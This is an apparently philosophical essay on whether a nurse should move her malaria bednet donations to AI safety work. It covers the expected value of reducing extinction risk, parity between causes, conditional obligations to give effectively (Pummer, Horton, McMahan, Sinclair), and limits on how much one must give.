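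If r is 20 per cent and the population stays at 8 billion, getting through this century is worth five centuries, or 4 trillion years of life. People now alive have about 260 billion years left between them. Including future people therefore makes a given reduction in risk about 15 times as valuable, and the break-even value of d against bednets falls from 0.0045 to about 0.0003 percentage points. This helps the friend considerably, though far less than the commenter's assumption, which multiplied the value by about 10^26. But if the friend tries to impress the nurse by saying that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk every century, he makes each percentage point of reduction worth less than if he had said 2 per cent.

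Thorstad considers assumptions that make reducing risk more valuable. Later centuries might be worth more, because more people live in them or because people live better. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, and value that grows with the square of the number of centuries, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. At the same level of risk, if value stays constant but the cut applies to every century, it is worth five-ninths of the present century's value.

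The best reply is that the risk will not stay high. Perhaps humanity is in a dangerous period, with new technologies it hasn't yet learned to manage, and will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If it is true, cutting this century's risk also improves the chance of reaching a long and safe future. The table shows the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, in multiples of v, if the risk is 20 per cent per century until the dangerous period ends.

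| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, the same cut would be worth 0.1. So the hypothesis can raise the value of AI safety work more than a thousandfold, but only if the dangerous period is short and the time after it is very safe. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should put a lot of effort into surviving it, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

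Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail in either about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which societies have more to lose as they get richer, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that in the model, consumption is the source of the risk, whereas the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technology. He sets aside an argument that matters more for the friend, that AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. If that is true, getting AI right could be worth much more than surviving one danger among many. Establishing it would take a good deal of argument, and the nurse may reasonably be unconvinced.

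Some philosophers would object to counting future people in this way. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone, and thought the second much worse because it would end human history. An equivalence view instead holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and death it involves, so the second war is worse only by the extra 1 per cent of deaths. On this view, if everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity could die out without anything bad happening. Jan Narveson's utilitarianism gives some support to this view, since he held that we ought to make people happy but have no duty to create happy people.

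Someone with an equivalence view can use the formula S/(dN) almost unchanged. She should set N to the number of people who would be alive when the catastrophe came, including those born between now and then. She can ignore how many centuries might have followed.

The value of reducing extinction risk also depends on whether the future would be good. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* notes that animals vastly outnumber people and that their average welfare is probably negative, so the value of the world may depend mostly on them. It also discusses the view that no amount of happiness could justify some amounts of suffering. A person who accepts either claim can't assume that v is positive, as the friend does.

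### Comparable but not equal

Suppose the nurse works through all this and can't say that either cause is more important. Philosophers have a simple argument, called the small-improvement argument, that the two aren't equally important either. Imagine that a donor offers to add £50 to any gift she makes to AI safety. If her £3,500 would have done exactly as much good in either place, the extra £50 should make AI safety the better choice. Yet she would probably still be unable to say which was better, so the two weren't equal to begin with.

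They disagree about what it shows. Joseph Raz concluded that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. John Broome thinks that in many such cases "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal, and she calls such things "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and making one of them slightly more creative wouldn't settle the question. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter. If we imagine that painter improving by small steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo, it would be strange for one small step to make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

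Much of the nurse's difficulty in comparing the causes must come from not knowing d, and she can't treat them as on a par until she has made some effort to find it. But even if she knew d exactly, she would still have to weigh a good chance of saving one child against a tiny chance of saving everyone, and perhaps the interests of living people against those of people who may never exist. No further fact about AI would settle that for her, so Chang's relation may well apply to whatever difficulty remains.

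Comparability, unlike equality, is not transitive. In the example, a gift to AI safety is comparable to malaria control, and malaria control is comparable to the same gift with £50 added. But the larger gift is clearly better than the smaller one.

This causes trouble for anyone who substitutes in stages. A man who accepts a duty to help prevent an AI catastrophe might decide that malaria control is comparable to it. Treating river blindness then seems comparable to malaria control, guide dogs for blind people seem not far behind that, and a riding school for blind children seems not far behind guide dogs. The riding school shares a village hall with a music society, and after a few more steps he is restoring the church organ. He could defend each step as a close call, and if he took one every couple of years, he might never notice how far he was moving from the original cause.

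His mistake is to compare each new cause only with the one before it. He needs to show that his final cause is comparable to the danger that gave him the duty, and the organ clearly is not. The nurse makes only one substitution and compares malaria directly with AI, so she avoids this mistake. If she later wants to replace malaria control with something else, she will have to compare the new cause with AI as well as with malaria.

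### How close is close enough

The nurse might say that two causes are comparable if she can do no more than ten times as much good through either one as through the other. A difference smaller than that would not settle which one she must help. This threshold allows for errors in the estimates. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and uses them mainly to find large differences. In March 2024 it made two grants to the same charity for the same malaria medicine, and estimated that saving a life would cost $3,500 in one part of Nigeria and $6,500 in Togo. Estimates also vary between evaluators. In 2022 Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, rated a set of grants 18 per cent more cost-effective than GiveWell did.

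But a factor of ten is too wide a margin when the numbers are reliable. If the nurse knew that £3,500 would save one child through bednets or nine through vaccination, she could hardly say the difference was too small to matter. For AI, though, plausible guesses about d range from below zero to more than forty times the break-even value, so she often can't tell whether the two causes are within a factor of ten of each other.

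People also tend to apply this kind of test to whole fields. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child’s life* describes research in which experts estimated a much larger difference between average and top charities than the public did. So even if the best malaria charity is comparable to the best AI safety organisation, an average malaria charity may not be. The nurse has to compare the specific bednets with the specific grant her friend has in mind.

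Another possible threshold is reasonable disagreement, which makes two causes comparable if informed and reasonable people disagree about which is more important. Malaria and AI would pass easily. However, people might disagree because half of them think AI safety is a thousand times more valuable and the other half think it is worthless, in which case nobody believes the causes are close. The test is also too lenient if the nurse has looked at the evidence and is confident that AI matters far more. She can't then choose malaria control merely because other reasonable people would disagree with her.

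The most defensible threshold is that two causes are comparably important if she can't clearly rank them after a reasonable effort. The effort is necessary because otherwise she could make any two causes comparable by refusing to read about them. She also can't conclude that there is no clear ranking just because nobody knows whether AI safety work succeeds. Suppose she thinks $1 billion has a one in twenty chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points and would otherwise do nothing. The expected cut is 0.005 percentage points, which is about twice the break-even value in deaths and slightly above it in years of life. That would give the friend a real argument, even though she thinks the money would probably be wasted.

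But if she also thinks there is one chance in twenty that the work would raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cut is zero. She can't reliably check either probability, and modest changes to them reverse the ranking. If she counts only people now alive, or holds an equivalence view, she can therefore reasonably say that she has no clear ranking and that premise 3 is true for her. This would be much harder to say if she were confident that future people count equally, that the dangerous period will be short, and that the work does more good than harm. She would then have a clear ranking and have to ask whether a difference in importance obliges her to choose the better cause.

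### Spreading help across causes

A donor who can't rank the two causes may find it natural to give to both. A large fund often has good reason to do this, because it fills the best opportunities first and each further million does less good than the last. Eventually, the next grant in its preferred field does no more good than the first grant in another, and from then on it should fund both.

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell lowered its threshold for funding programmes because it expected more money to come in. GiveWell measures programmes against the good done by giving cash to very poor people. Until this year, it funded only programmes that it estimated to be at least 8 times as cost-effective as giving cash. The threshold is now 6 times, and GiveWell estimates that the change may lead to around $90 million in grants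 this year that it might not otherwise have made.

Much of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the funder wants its threshold for global health grants to move closer to GiveWell's. If the two thresholds differ, Coefficient Giving could do more good with the same money by moving some of it to the field with the higher threshold. It has also halved its threshold, and will now fund a health grant that saves a year of healthy life for $100.

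None of this applies to the nurse, because her £3,500 is a few millionths of what GiveWell expects to grant this year, far too little to change what the next pound achieves in either field. If AI safety is the better use of her first £100, it is also the better use of the rest. A small donor who wants to do the most good should normally give all her donations to the cause she thinks best, and leave balancing between causes to the large funds.

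If a large funder kept moving money between malaria control and AI safety until the last dollar did equal good in both, premise 3 would be true for every small donor, whatever the size of the two dangers. Coefficient Giving describes this kind of balancing among its global health grants, but it does not claim to have balanced them against its work on AI. Doing that would require an agreed estimate of d and an agreed view about future people.

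Uncertainty about such moral questions gives a fund another reason to spread its money. A funder that is unsure whether future people count as much as living ones can set aside part of its budget for the best opportunities under each view, so that its whole budget doesn't depend on a philosophical claim that may be false. Coefficient Giving calls this worldview diversification. Its staff disagree about how far to take it. One sees GiveWell's safer and better-evidenced grants as a modestly valuable form of it, while another thinks comparing thresholds already captures that benefit.

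The case is weaker for the nurse. One approach to moral uncertainty is to weigh each view by how likely she thinks it is to be true, then choose the option that does best overall. Her money is too little to reduce the returns to either cause, so on this approach she would give it all to one of them. Another approach treats her moral views as members of a parliament who bargain over what to do. They might agree to split the £3,500, or to leave it with malaria control provided that she writes the letter about AI.

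A donor may want to be sure of having done some good in her life, and bednets serve that aim better than a one-in-two-billion chance of doing any good. That wish is understandable, but it is more about her own record than about the people she could help. They face whatever risks remain after everyone has given, and splitting one donor's gift between causes does not make them safer.

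## Whether someone who helps must choose the better cause

Suppose the nurse looks into it and does reach a clear ranking, concluding that her £3,500 would do about ten times as much good in AI safety as in bednets. Premise 3 is then false for her, but she may still not think she has to move the money. She tells her friend that he would have said nothing if she had spent it on a new kitchen. If she was free to keep the money, she argues, surely she is free to give it to any good cause she likes.

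Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give*, estimates that about half of the people he has asked, at least three hundred of them, find this line of thought plausible. He calls it the Common Assumption: if helping is optional, so is the choice of which helpful act to perform. He thinks it is false. Someone who has no duty to give away a sum of money may still have a conditional obligation to give it to the better charity if she gives it at all. On his view, it would be permissible for the nurse to buy the kitchen or fund AI safety, but wrong for her to pay for the bednets.

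The idea of a conditional obligation is useful to effective altruists. They have long had a clear standard for where people ought to give, as Berg (2023) observes, but no equally clear one for how much. A conditional obligation lets them insist on the best charities without saying how much anyone must give. But it also has the odd implication that a nurse who buys bednets instead of giving to a better charity acts wrongly, while her colleague who spends the money on a new kitchen does not.

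### The collapsing building

In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton imagines a building that is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, or you can let the rubble crush your arms and save either one child or both. Most people think you may do nothing, because losing your arms is a great sacrifice. They also think it would be wrong to save only one child, since saving both would injure you no further.

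These two judgements lead to what Horton calls the all or nothing problem. Suppose you are not going to save both children. Saving one is wrong and saving neither is permissible, so if you should always choose a permissible act over a wrong one, you ought to let both children die. McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, gives a version that is even harder to accept. By making a great sacrifice, a racist could save a white person, or save her and a black person together, but he is willing to save only the white person. McMahan finds it inconceivable that morality should require her to die because of her rescuer's attitudes.

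Horton's solution is to deny that everyone may do nothing. The loss of your arms was your excuse for doing nothing. But Horton thinks we must be able to justify our acts to the people they affect, and if you are willing to lose your arms for one child, you can't give that loss as your reason for leaving the other. So anyone willing to make the sacrifice has to save both children, and only someone unwilling may do nothing. On this view, nobody has to let both children die on the ground that she won't save them both. But the view seems to leave little room for heroism, because anyone willing to give up her arms for the two children would only be doing her duty.

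A simpler solution is to reject the rule that one should always choose a permissible act over a wrong one. Saving one child is wrong only because you could save two at no greater sacrifice. It doesn't follow that you should save none if you refuse to save two. A doctor can tell a patient to give up smoking and add that, if he won't, he should at least smoke less. She can say this without contradicting herself or approving of light smoking. Similarly, we can tell a rescuer that she ought to save both children if she saves either, but that if she won't save both, she should still save one.

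The nurse's friend needs some solution of this kind. Otherwise he might persuade her that buying bednets is wrong and keeping the money is permissible, and she might cancel her standing order, which saves nearly one child a year, and buy the kitchen instead. Such a solution lets him consistently tell her that she ought to move the money to AI safety, and that if she won't, she should keep donating it for bednets.

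### The guide dog and the runaway trains

Pummer starts from an example that effective altruists often cite. A donor with $40,000 can pay to train a guide dog for one blind person in the United States, or for operations in Africa that reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, in two thousand people. According to the Common Assumption, a donor who is permitted to keep the $40,000 is also permitted to spend it on the dog.

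Pummer tests that assumption with a case of two runaway trains. One is heading for one stranger and the other for a hundred. You can stop either train by putting your arm on the track, but the tracks are too far apart for you to stop both. It is permissible to keep your arm, and it is permissible to give it up to save the hundred, but it seems wrong to give it up to save the one. If that is right, helping can be optional even when the choice of whom to help is not.

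He supports the verdict with a principle he calls Avoid Gratuitous Worseness. In its weakest form, the principle is that it is wrong to do something much worse than another available act if the better act would require no greater sacrifice and all else is equal. The principle doesn't require there to be a best charity. Several charities may be better than all the rest even if nobody can rank them against one another, and a donor can choose freely among them. The principle applies to the nurse only because she has found a large difference between malaria control and AI safety. If she had no clear ranking of the two, it would allow her to choose either.

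Pummer rejects the complaint that doing nothing can't be better behaviour than doing some good, because whether an act is wrong can depend on what else the person could have done. If the hundred were not there, it would be permissible, even admirable, to lose an arm to save the one. With the hundred on the other track, saving the one involves "a deliberate refusal to do something much better at no extra cost". Someone who does nothing at least avoids a heavy loss, a reason he can give to everyone on the tracks.

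People have at least as strong a right to their arms as to their savings, and their right to their arms doesn't make it acceptable to save the one. The nurse therefore can't treat money differently on the grounds that it is her property. Pummer also points out that if giving away $1,000 to save a life would leave you no worse off overall, perhaps because you enjoy helping, it would be wrong to keep the money even though it is yours. So when keeping it is permissible, that must be because giving it up is a sacrifice, and the sacrifice is the same size whichever charity receives the money.

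A donor might respond to all this by giving nothing. Pummer offers two possible answers about whether she may do so and doesn't choose between them. The first is that she acts permissibly but shows a defect of character. The second is that whether she acts permissibly depends on her reason. She may keep the money because she would miss it, but not merely to avoid giving to the wrong charity, since she could have avoided that by giving to the right one. The second answer would make it harder for the nurse to justify cancelling her standing order in protest at her friend's argument.

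### Doing good and answering claims

Pummer's claim first appeared in a December 2014 blog post, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Optional whether to give, therefore optional where to give?*, and philosophers have argued about it since. *PEA Soup Discussion of “Whether and Where to Give”* (Pummer 2017) announced an online discussion of the article, with a critical précis by the philosopher Johann Frick. Pummer and Horton were working on a joint defence at the time.

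*Effective altruism for everyone* (Horton and Pummer, 2017) starts from a principle called Costless Good, on which it is wrong to incur a cost to promote a good when you could incur the same cost to promote a greater one. This explains why you shouldn't give up your arm to save one stranger when you could save five. But the principle also applies to goods that nobody needs. Suppose two village halls want your old piano, and one would get more enjoyment out of it. Costless Good seems too strict here, because it implies that you would wrong nobody by keeping the piano but would act wrongly by giving it to the hall that would enjoy it less.

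Sinclair (2018), in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, argues that the step from rescue cases to charity fails. He distinguishes half-hearted from thoroughgoing non-consequentialism. On both views, you may keep your spare kidney. The half-hearted non-consequentialist thinks you are morally required to do the most good but are excused here because an operation is a lot to ask. Once you agree to the operation, the excuse lapses, and she will expect the kidney to go wherever it does the most good. The thoroughgoing non-consequentialist thinks nobody was entitled to your kidney in the first place. She never accepted that requirement, so she has no such reason to tell you where the kidney should go.

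The alternative in Sinclair (2018) starts from particular people's claims to help. Any help beyond what those claims require is a favour. If the nurse's £3,500 is a favour, she does nothing wrong by doing a smaller favour than she could have. Sinclair's approach can still explain why it is wrong to leave the second child under the building, because he too has a claim, and meeting it would take nothing from anyone.

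Horton and Pummer have a second principle, Costless Aid, meant for people who think like this. Under this principle, someone has a claim to aid if she is badly enough off and you can benefit her enough. It is wrong to incur a cost to satisfy one set of claims when you could incur the same cost to satisfy a weightier set. This excludes the village halls, because nobody has a claim to a piano. The two thousand people with trachoma do have claims, which together are surely weightier than one person's claim to a guide dog.

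The implications of Costless Aid for AI are less clear. On the earlier figures, £3,500 given to AI safety has roughly a one in two billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. If a claim weakens as the chance of helping falls, each person alive has almost no claim to the nurse's money, while a child who sleeps under one of her nets has a much stronger one. The friend could reply that billions of very weak claims add up, or that what matters is how much people would lose in a catastrophe, which is everything. Both replies are disputable. He also cannot easily add the claims of people who might live in later centuries, since it is doubtful that someone who may never exist has a claim on anybody. So even if he is right that AI safety does ten times as much expected good, he can use that figure directly only with Costless Good, the more controversial principle.

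In his 2024 article on *The Rules of Rescue*, Sinclair responds to Pummer's claim that each of us has a requiring reason to prevent harm to others. The claim matters to Pummer's case for effective giving, which he told University of Illinois Press he makes by analogy with nearby rescues. Someone could accept a duty to rescue the child in the pond but deny that a charity appeal gives her any reason of that kind. Pummer's *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy* (2025) defends the claim with a case in which someone is drowning thousands of miles away and you can put a life buoy within his reach by pressing a button. Many other people could press it, but you know they won't. It seems you must press it, even if that requires a significant sacrifice, so distance and the presence of other helpers can't remove the reason. Pummer admits that giving to charity differs from this case in other ways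 but thinks we still have a strong reason to give despite all of them. The nurse has already accepted that she has such a reason where AI is concerned. A reader who hasn't could reject the friend's argument at an earlier step than she can.

### Choosing before paying

McMahan sympathises with effective altruism but thinks these rescue cases differ importantly from ordinary giving. In an example he discusses from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, a woman runs into a burning building and finds a child and a caged bird. She can carry only one, and she takes the bird. This is plainly wrong, although she had no duty to go in. McMahan argues that the danger was her excuse for not saving the child, but she has already faced it by the time she reaches him, so she can now save him at no further risk to herself. Her duty would be the same if the crowd outside had thrown her in against her will.

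Now suppose that the child is near one entrance and the bird near another, and that she has time to use only one. She loves birds, so she goes in where the bird is. At no point could she have saved the child without making a further sacrifice. If she did wrong, McMahan says, we need some other explanation of why. He thinks most giving is like this, because the donor chooses the charity before she parts with the money. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left most of a fortune of between $3 billion and $8 billion to a trust whose first stated purpose was the care of dogs. This argument doesn't show that she did anything impermissible with whatever part of the money was truly hers to give.

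This explanation has surprising results. Many people put money into a donor-advised fund, an account that commits it to charity before they have decided which charities will receive it. Such a donor is like the woman already inside the building, because she has already made her sacrifice and only has to choose whom to help. By McMahan's reasoning, she should choose the better charity unless she has a weighty reason not to. The same seems to be true of a foundation's staff, who give away money that somebody else has already given up. Yet a donor who writes a cheque directly to a worse charity would escape criticism, and it is hard to believe that the method of giving matters so much.

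Pummer's train example also counts against McMahan's argument. You choose a track before you lose your arm, just as a donor chooses a charity before she gives, and it still seems wrong to choose the track with one person on it. McMahan himself finds it counterintuitive that the woman may use the entrance nearer the bird. In a passage added to the proofs of his chapter, he concedes that his reasoning has other unwelcome implications. Suppose you can defend someone from an attacker in two ways that are equally effective and equally burdensome to you, but only one of them injures the attacker. If you have no duty to intervene, McMahan's argument seems to imply that you may choose the way that injures him.

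McMahan is also troubled by the opposite view, because of the racist rescuer. He suggests that some acts may be wrong but not impermissible. Such an act is wrong because the person ought to do something else, but it isn't impermissible because it is morally better than some other act that is permissible. He is not confident that this is coherent, but it describes the nurse rather well. If AI safety really is ten times better, she ought to move her money, but what she is doing is still better than buying a kitchen, which is permissible.

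### How many gifts meet the condition

The principles discussed so far apply when the better gift requires no greater sacrifice from the donor than the worse one. Berkey (2020), in *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, argues that few real gifts meet the conditions for an obligation to choose the better cause. The nurse, for example, cares about malaria because of patients she once looked after, so if she gave to AI safety she would give up the satisfaction of helping people like them as well as £3,500. Most donors have some reason for preferring their own charity. Berkey concludes that effective altruists can't stay neutral about how much morality demands, and have to say that well-off people have fairly demanding duties to give, whether or not those people want to. McMahan recommends a similar strategy.

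Pummer anticipates part of this. He changes the train case so that you would lose your arm and get a mild sore throat if you saved the hundred, but lose only the arm if you saved the one. It still seems wrong to save the one. He therefore thinks the principle should also cover better acts that require slightly more sacrifice, and is inclined to extend it to some that require moderately more. He also points out that a donor who cares about blindness probably cares equally about several charities that treat it, some of which do far more good per dollar than others, so her attachment to the cause gives her no reason to pick a less effective one. Berkey's objection is more damaging when the better charity works for a different cause, which is what the friend recommends.

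The discussion has also concerned money that the donor may keep. If Berkey's advice is sound, the donor may not keep some of that money. Suppose the nurse has a duty to give away the £3,500. She then can't cite the loss of the money as a reason for not funding AI safety, because she has to give it away anyway. She can cite only the additional loss involved in funding AI safety instead of malaria control. So the friend's case for the better cause is at least as strong when the nurse has to give the money away as when she may keep it. McMahan goes further about the very rich. He thinks Helmsley had no moral right to most of her fortune, so her wishes about that money didn't matter and it ought to have gone where it would do the most good.

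To compare the views, suppose a woman can keep $10,000, give it to a charity that will save two people, or give it to another that will save ten. She has no special attachment to either charity. Losing the money would be a serious sacrifice for her, and nobody she could help is related to her or in her care.

| View | Keep $10,000 | Save two | Save ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
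| Common Assumption | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Pummer (2016) | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Horton | Permissible only if she is unwilling to give up the money | Wrong | Required if she is willing to give up the money |
| Costless Aid | Permissible | Wrong if the ten have weightier claims | Permissible |
| Sinclair | Permissible | Not wrong merely because it does less good | Permissible |
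| McMahan | Permissible | Not impermissible, but possibly wrong | Permissible |

Everyone discussed here, apart from consequentialists and, in some cases, Horton, thinks she may keep the money. They disagree about whether she may save two. If she has no reason for that choice, the case against it seems strong, and I doubt many people would defend it. Most donors do have a reason, so much depends on which reasons are good enough.

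### Music and medicine

In more recent work, Pummer explains why we are sometimes free to choose one option even when another is much better for other people. Suppose you can spend your working life in medicine or in music. You would enjoy both equally, but medicine pays much better, so it would be better for you overall. It would also save many lives, and music none. So you can't give the usual excuse for not helping, that it would make you worse off. Pummer still thinks, plausibly, that you are permitted to become a musician.

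Other explanations don't seem to show why you may refuse to become a doctor. Becoming one might be psychologically difficult, but you would still be free to refuse if a drug made it easy. You might simply prefer music, but a mere preference isn't enough to justify refusing. If you could save a stranger from a falling boulder by pressing a button, you would have to press it even if you would rather not.

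His own explanation, the Feature Choice View, is that you have a permitting reason to choose between options if and only if they differ in their valuable features, at least when nobody's rights are at stake. Music offers creativity and medicine offers wealth, among other things, and you may choose which kind of life to have. You may choose music even if the reasons clearly favour medicine, so the two options needn't be on a par in Chang's sense.

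The permission is stronger when the features differ more and when you care more about the ones you choose, but the difference matters more. A slight preference is enough when the options are very different, while even a passionate one adds little when they are nearly the same. Pummer imagines two careers that are identical except that you would wear red-tinted glasses in one and green-tinted glasses in the other. You don't mind which you wear, and the green-tinted career would save many lives. You would have to choose that career, even though the choice affects decades of your life. For the same reason, a man can't refuse to wade into a pond just because he feels strongly about his shoes, since refusing would only keep them clean.

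It also matters whose life the choice will shape. In one of Pummer's cases, you are driving to an interview that would start your music career. If you slow down, you will miss it and become a doctor, but you will be able to save a life by giving $1 to charity. You mildly prefer music, and Pummer thinks you may drive on. In a second case, you are driving a bus, and the interview belongs to a passenger you have never met, who also mildly prefers music. Here you must slow down. You have special authority over the shape of your own life, but a mild preference about a stranger's life doesn't justify letting someone die.

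Pummer concludes that if you could give the same amount of money either to help the passenger reach his interview or to save another stranger's life, the Feature Choice View wouldn't make it permissible to help the passenger. More generally, the view is compatible with the claim that it is often wrong to give to a less cost-effective charity.

The view seems to protect the choice of a career more than the choice of a charity, though this is an inference and Pummer doesn't discuss AI. Suppose the friend wants the nurse to retrain as an AI policy researcher. She would exchange wards, night shifts and patients for office work, for decades. Because those differences would be in her own life, she has a strong permission to remain a nurse, even if the research would pay better and do far more good. But if he only wants her to switch her regular donation to another charity, her daily life will stay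 the same. The switch would change who is helped and how, and those features belong almost entirely to strangers' lives. If she has only a mild preference for malaria control, the Feature Choice View gives her little protection.

Other requests fall in between. Giving up every weekend to campaign would change her life a good deal, but spending an evening on a letter would not. The view also doesn't specify how many lives would outweigh a strong permission. It may allow someone to choose music over a medical career that would save hundreds of people, but it would be surprising if it allowed the same choice to the only person who could prevent a catastrophe, though few people have reason to think they are in that position.

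### Attachment to a cause

Many donors have more than a mild preference for a cause. A man whose mother died of motor neurone disease might give $10,000 a year to research into it, knowing that the money would do much more good elsewhere. McMahan thinks that such donors' interest in a cause can make it permissible for them to do less good. If they moved the money, they would be giving up something that matters to them in addition to the money. Horton also allows an exception for donors who have an adequate personal reason to prefer a less effective charity. Racism is not an adequate reason, and neither is caring more about a bird than a child, but that leaves open which reasons are adequate.

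In his 2016 article, Pummer allows attachment to justify a small loss of good. If you are much more attached to one charity, you may give it your $1,000 even if another would do slightly more good with the money. But he suspects that a moderate setback to someone's projects, with no other loss to their well-being, doesn't excuse giving to a charity that would do much less good. He is less sure about a moderate loss of well-being. These two losses are hard to separate in the son's case, because supporting the research may be both a project of his and part of how he copes with her death.

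The Feature Choice View gives him a somewhat better defence. Pummer says that you can have a strong permission concerning a feature of other people's lives if you care about that feature more than minimally, at least when they care about it too. Patients with motor neurone disease want a treatment. Caring also comes in degrees. A son who runs a support group, helps to recruit patients for trials and knows their families has organised much of his life around the disease, so he has a better claim to the exception than a son who ticked a box on a form after the funeral. Even so, most of what his $10,000 buys will benefit strangers, and I doubt that his permission is as strong as his permission to choose his own job.

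There is also reason to be wary of giving attachment too much weight, because it depends on what has happened to people who have money to give. Many people who have lost relatives to diseases common in rich countries can afford to donate, whereas most people whose children die of malaria have little to spare. If attachment could always justify a donor's choice, work on dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a global AI catastrophe, would depend on the few people who find them interesting.

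But a donor doesn't have to choose between her attachment and the better cause, because money, unlike an arm, can be divided. Pummer suggests that a donor's personal concerns may permit her to give part of her donations to causes close to her heart, and that the rest should go where it does much more good. The nurse remembers her malaria patients and would be sorry to do nothing for people like them, but she hasn't built her life around the disease. If she still believes that AI safety is ten times better, she could leave £1,000 with malaria control for their sake. She would need another reason not to move the remaining £2,500, and the obvious one to try is that she has already given a great deal over the years.

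## How much help is enough, and whether help given elsewhere counts

Suppose the nurse has paid for bednets for ten years, at a total cost of £35,000, and her friend asks for another £100 for AI safety. Few people would accept saving £100, the price of a couple of meals out, as an excuse for letting someone die. But giving it would bring her total to £35,100, more than a year's pay, and her fourth premise, that she has given enough, depends on considering that total rather than the £100 alone.

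### One sacrifice at a time or all of them together

Cullity distinguishes two ways of judging a sacrifice, which Brand-Ballard explains in a review of Cullity's book *The Moral Demands of Affluence*. An iterative approach treats each further life a person could save as though it were the first. An aggregative approach takes account of what she has already sacrificed by contributing.

Cullity argues that an iterative approach leads to what he calls the Extreme Demand. An affluent person must keep giving until there are no more lives to save, or until her share of the cost of saving one more would be a large enough sacrifice to excuse her. Since that share is very small, she would be close to poverty before she could stop. Cullity also thinks there is a good case for the iterative approach. The reason to help someone is that he needs help, and his need is no smaller because the helper has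 already helped other people.

In the end, though, Cullity rejects the Extreme Demand. He argues that part of the reason to save a drowning man is that the man has friends and plans to go back to. If the Extreme Demand were true, it would be wrong for the man to devote much of his life to them, because he ought to be giving nearly everything away. But a person's interest in having something can't be a reason to help him get it if it would be wrong for him to have it. For example, nobody ought to help a gangster fix his jammed gun. So the Extreme Demand would imply that the man's friendships and plans are no reason to pull him out of the water. Cullity thinks they plainly are a reason, and concludes that people may pursue goods of this kind.

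Brand-Ballard is not convinced. Suppose you drop a bag of diamonds in a river, most of them stolen but a few your own. Your interest in your own diamonds still gives a passer-by some reason to fish out the bag, even if the theft gives him a stronger reason not to. Similarly, the drowning man's friendships can be a reason to save him even if he ought to have given them less of his time. Letting him drown also won't make anybody more generous. This seems a good reply, and it leaves intact the case that Cullity himself made for the Extreme Demand.

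Even if Cullity's argument succeeds, it protects the nurse mainly because of what she would be giving up. In *Requirement* (2004), a chapter of the book, he holds that some personal spending is defensible and some is not. If the £100 would pay for a train ticket to see her sister, she could probably keep it. A new sofa would be harder to defend. Ten years of donating bednets wouldn't make it much easier, since Cullity doesn't want people to refuse the next person by pointing to those they have already helped, which the substitution argument would let them do.

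### Doing one's share

The philosopher Liam Murphy proposes a limit that suits her better. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argues that beneficence cannot require a person to sacrifice more than she would have to if everyone did their share, so other people's failure to help does not increase hers.

The nurse's share might be small. At $5,500 a life, preventing all 600,000 malaria deaths a year would cost $3.3 billion, or $3.30 each from a billion well-off people. The real cost would be much higher, since the last deaths would be far harder to prevent than the first. Malaria is also only one of many problems people need help with. But a tenth of her income may well be more than her share of the whole burden. If so, she has done enough, even though all her money went to one cause, because Murphy's limit applies to her total sacrifice.

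Limiting the duty to a fair share leaves people in danger when others fail to help. Suppose a nurse and five other adults are on a beach, and six children are in difficulty in the water. The nurse pulls out one child while the other adults go to buy ice cream. She has done her share, but five children are still in the water near her. Singer argued that idle bystanders don't reduce her duty to those children. According to Brand-Ballard, Cullity objects that people who are still willing to help have a duty to form a new group and divide the remaining work fairly. When few people are willing, each fair share is large, and Cullity thinks it grows until it matches what the Extreme Demand requires. Richard Arneson also concludes, in *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?*, that limits based on fairness and other people's compliance fail.

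The nurse has a legitimate complaint of unfairness against the people buying ice cream, but not against the children. The same holds for AI if hardly anyone is working to prevent a catastrophe, since most of the people who would die in it are not the ones who failed to do their share.

### Ten per cent

In practice, many donors use a much simpler limit, a tenth of their income. *Proportional Giving* traces this idea back to the tithe in Deuteronomy and quotes an early version of the pledge taken by members of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10 per cent. Members promised to give the money to whichever organisations could best use it to help people in developing countries. Bednets clearly qualified, but a grant for testing AI systems in London would have been hard to count towards the pledge.

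The blogger Scott Alexander defended the figure of a tenth for good causes generally in his 2014 essay *Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable*. He was writing partly for readers who felt guilty about not doing enough political activism. He argued that we can weigh the good done by different causes on one scale, so a person who is no use at protests can give money to an effective charity instead. He thought that demanding everything she could give would leave her feeling guilty and doing nothing. People already recognise a tenth as a standard and can meet it, so he thought we should say that anyone who gives it has done their duty. He added that if everybody gave a tenth, there would be enough money to deal with a great many of the world's problems.

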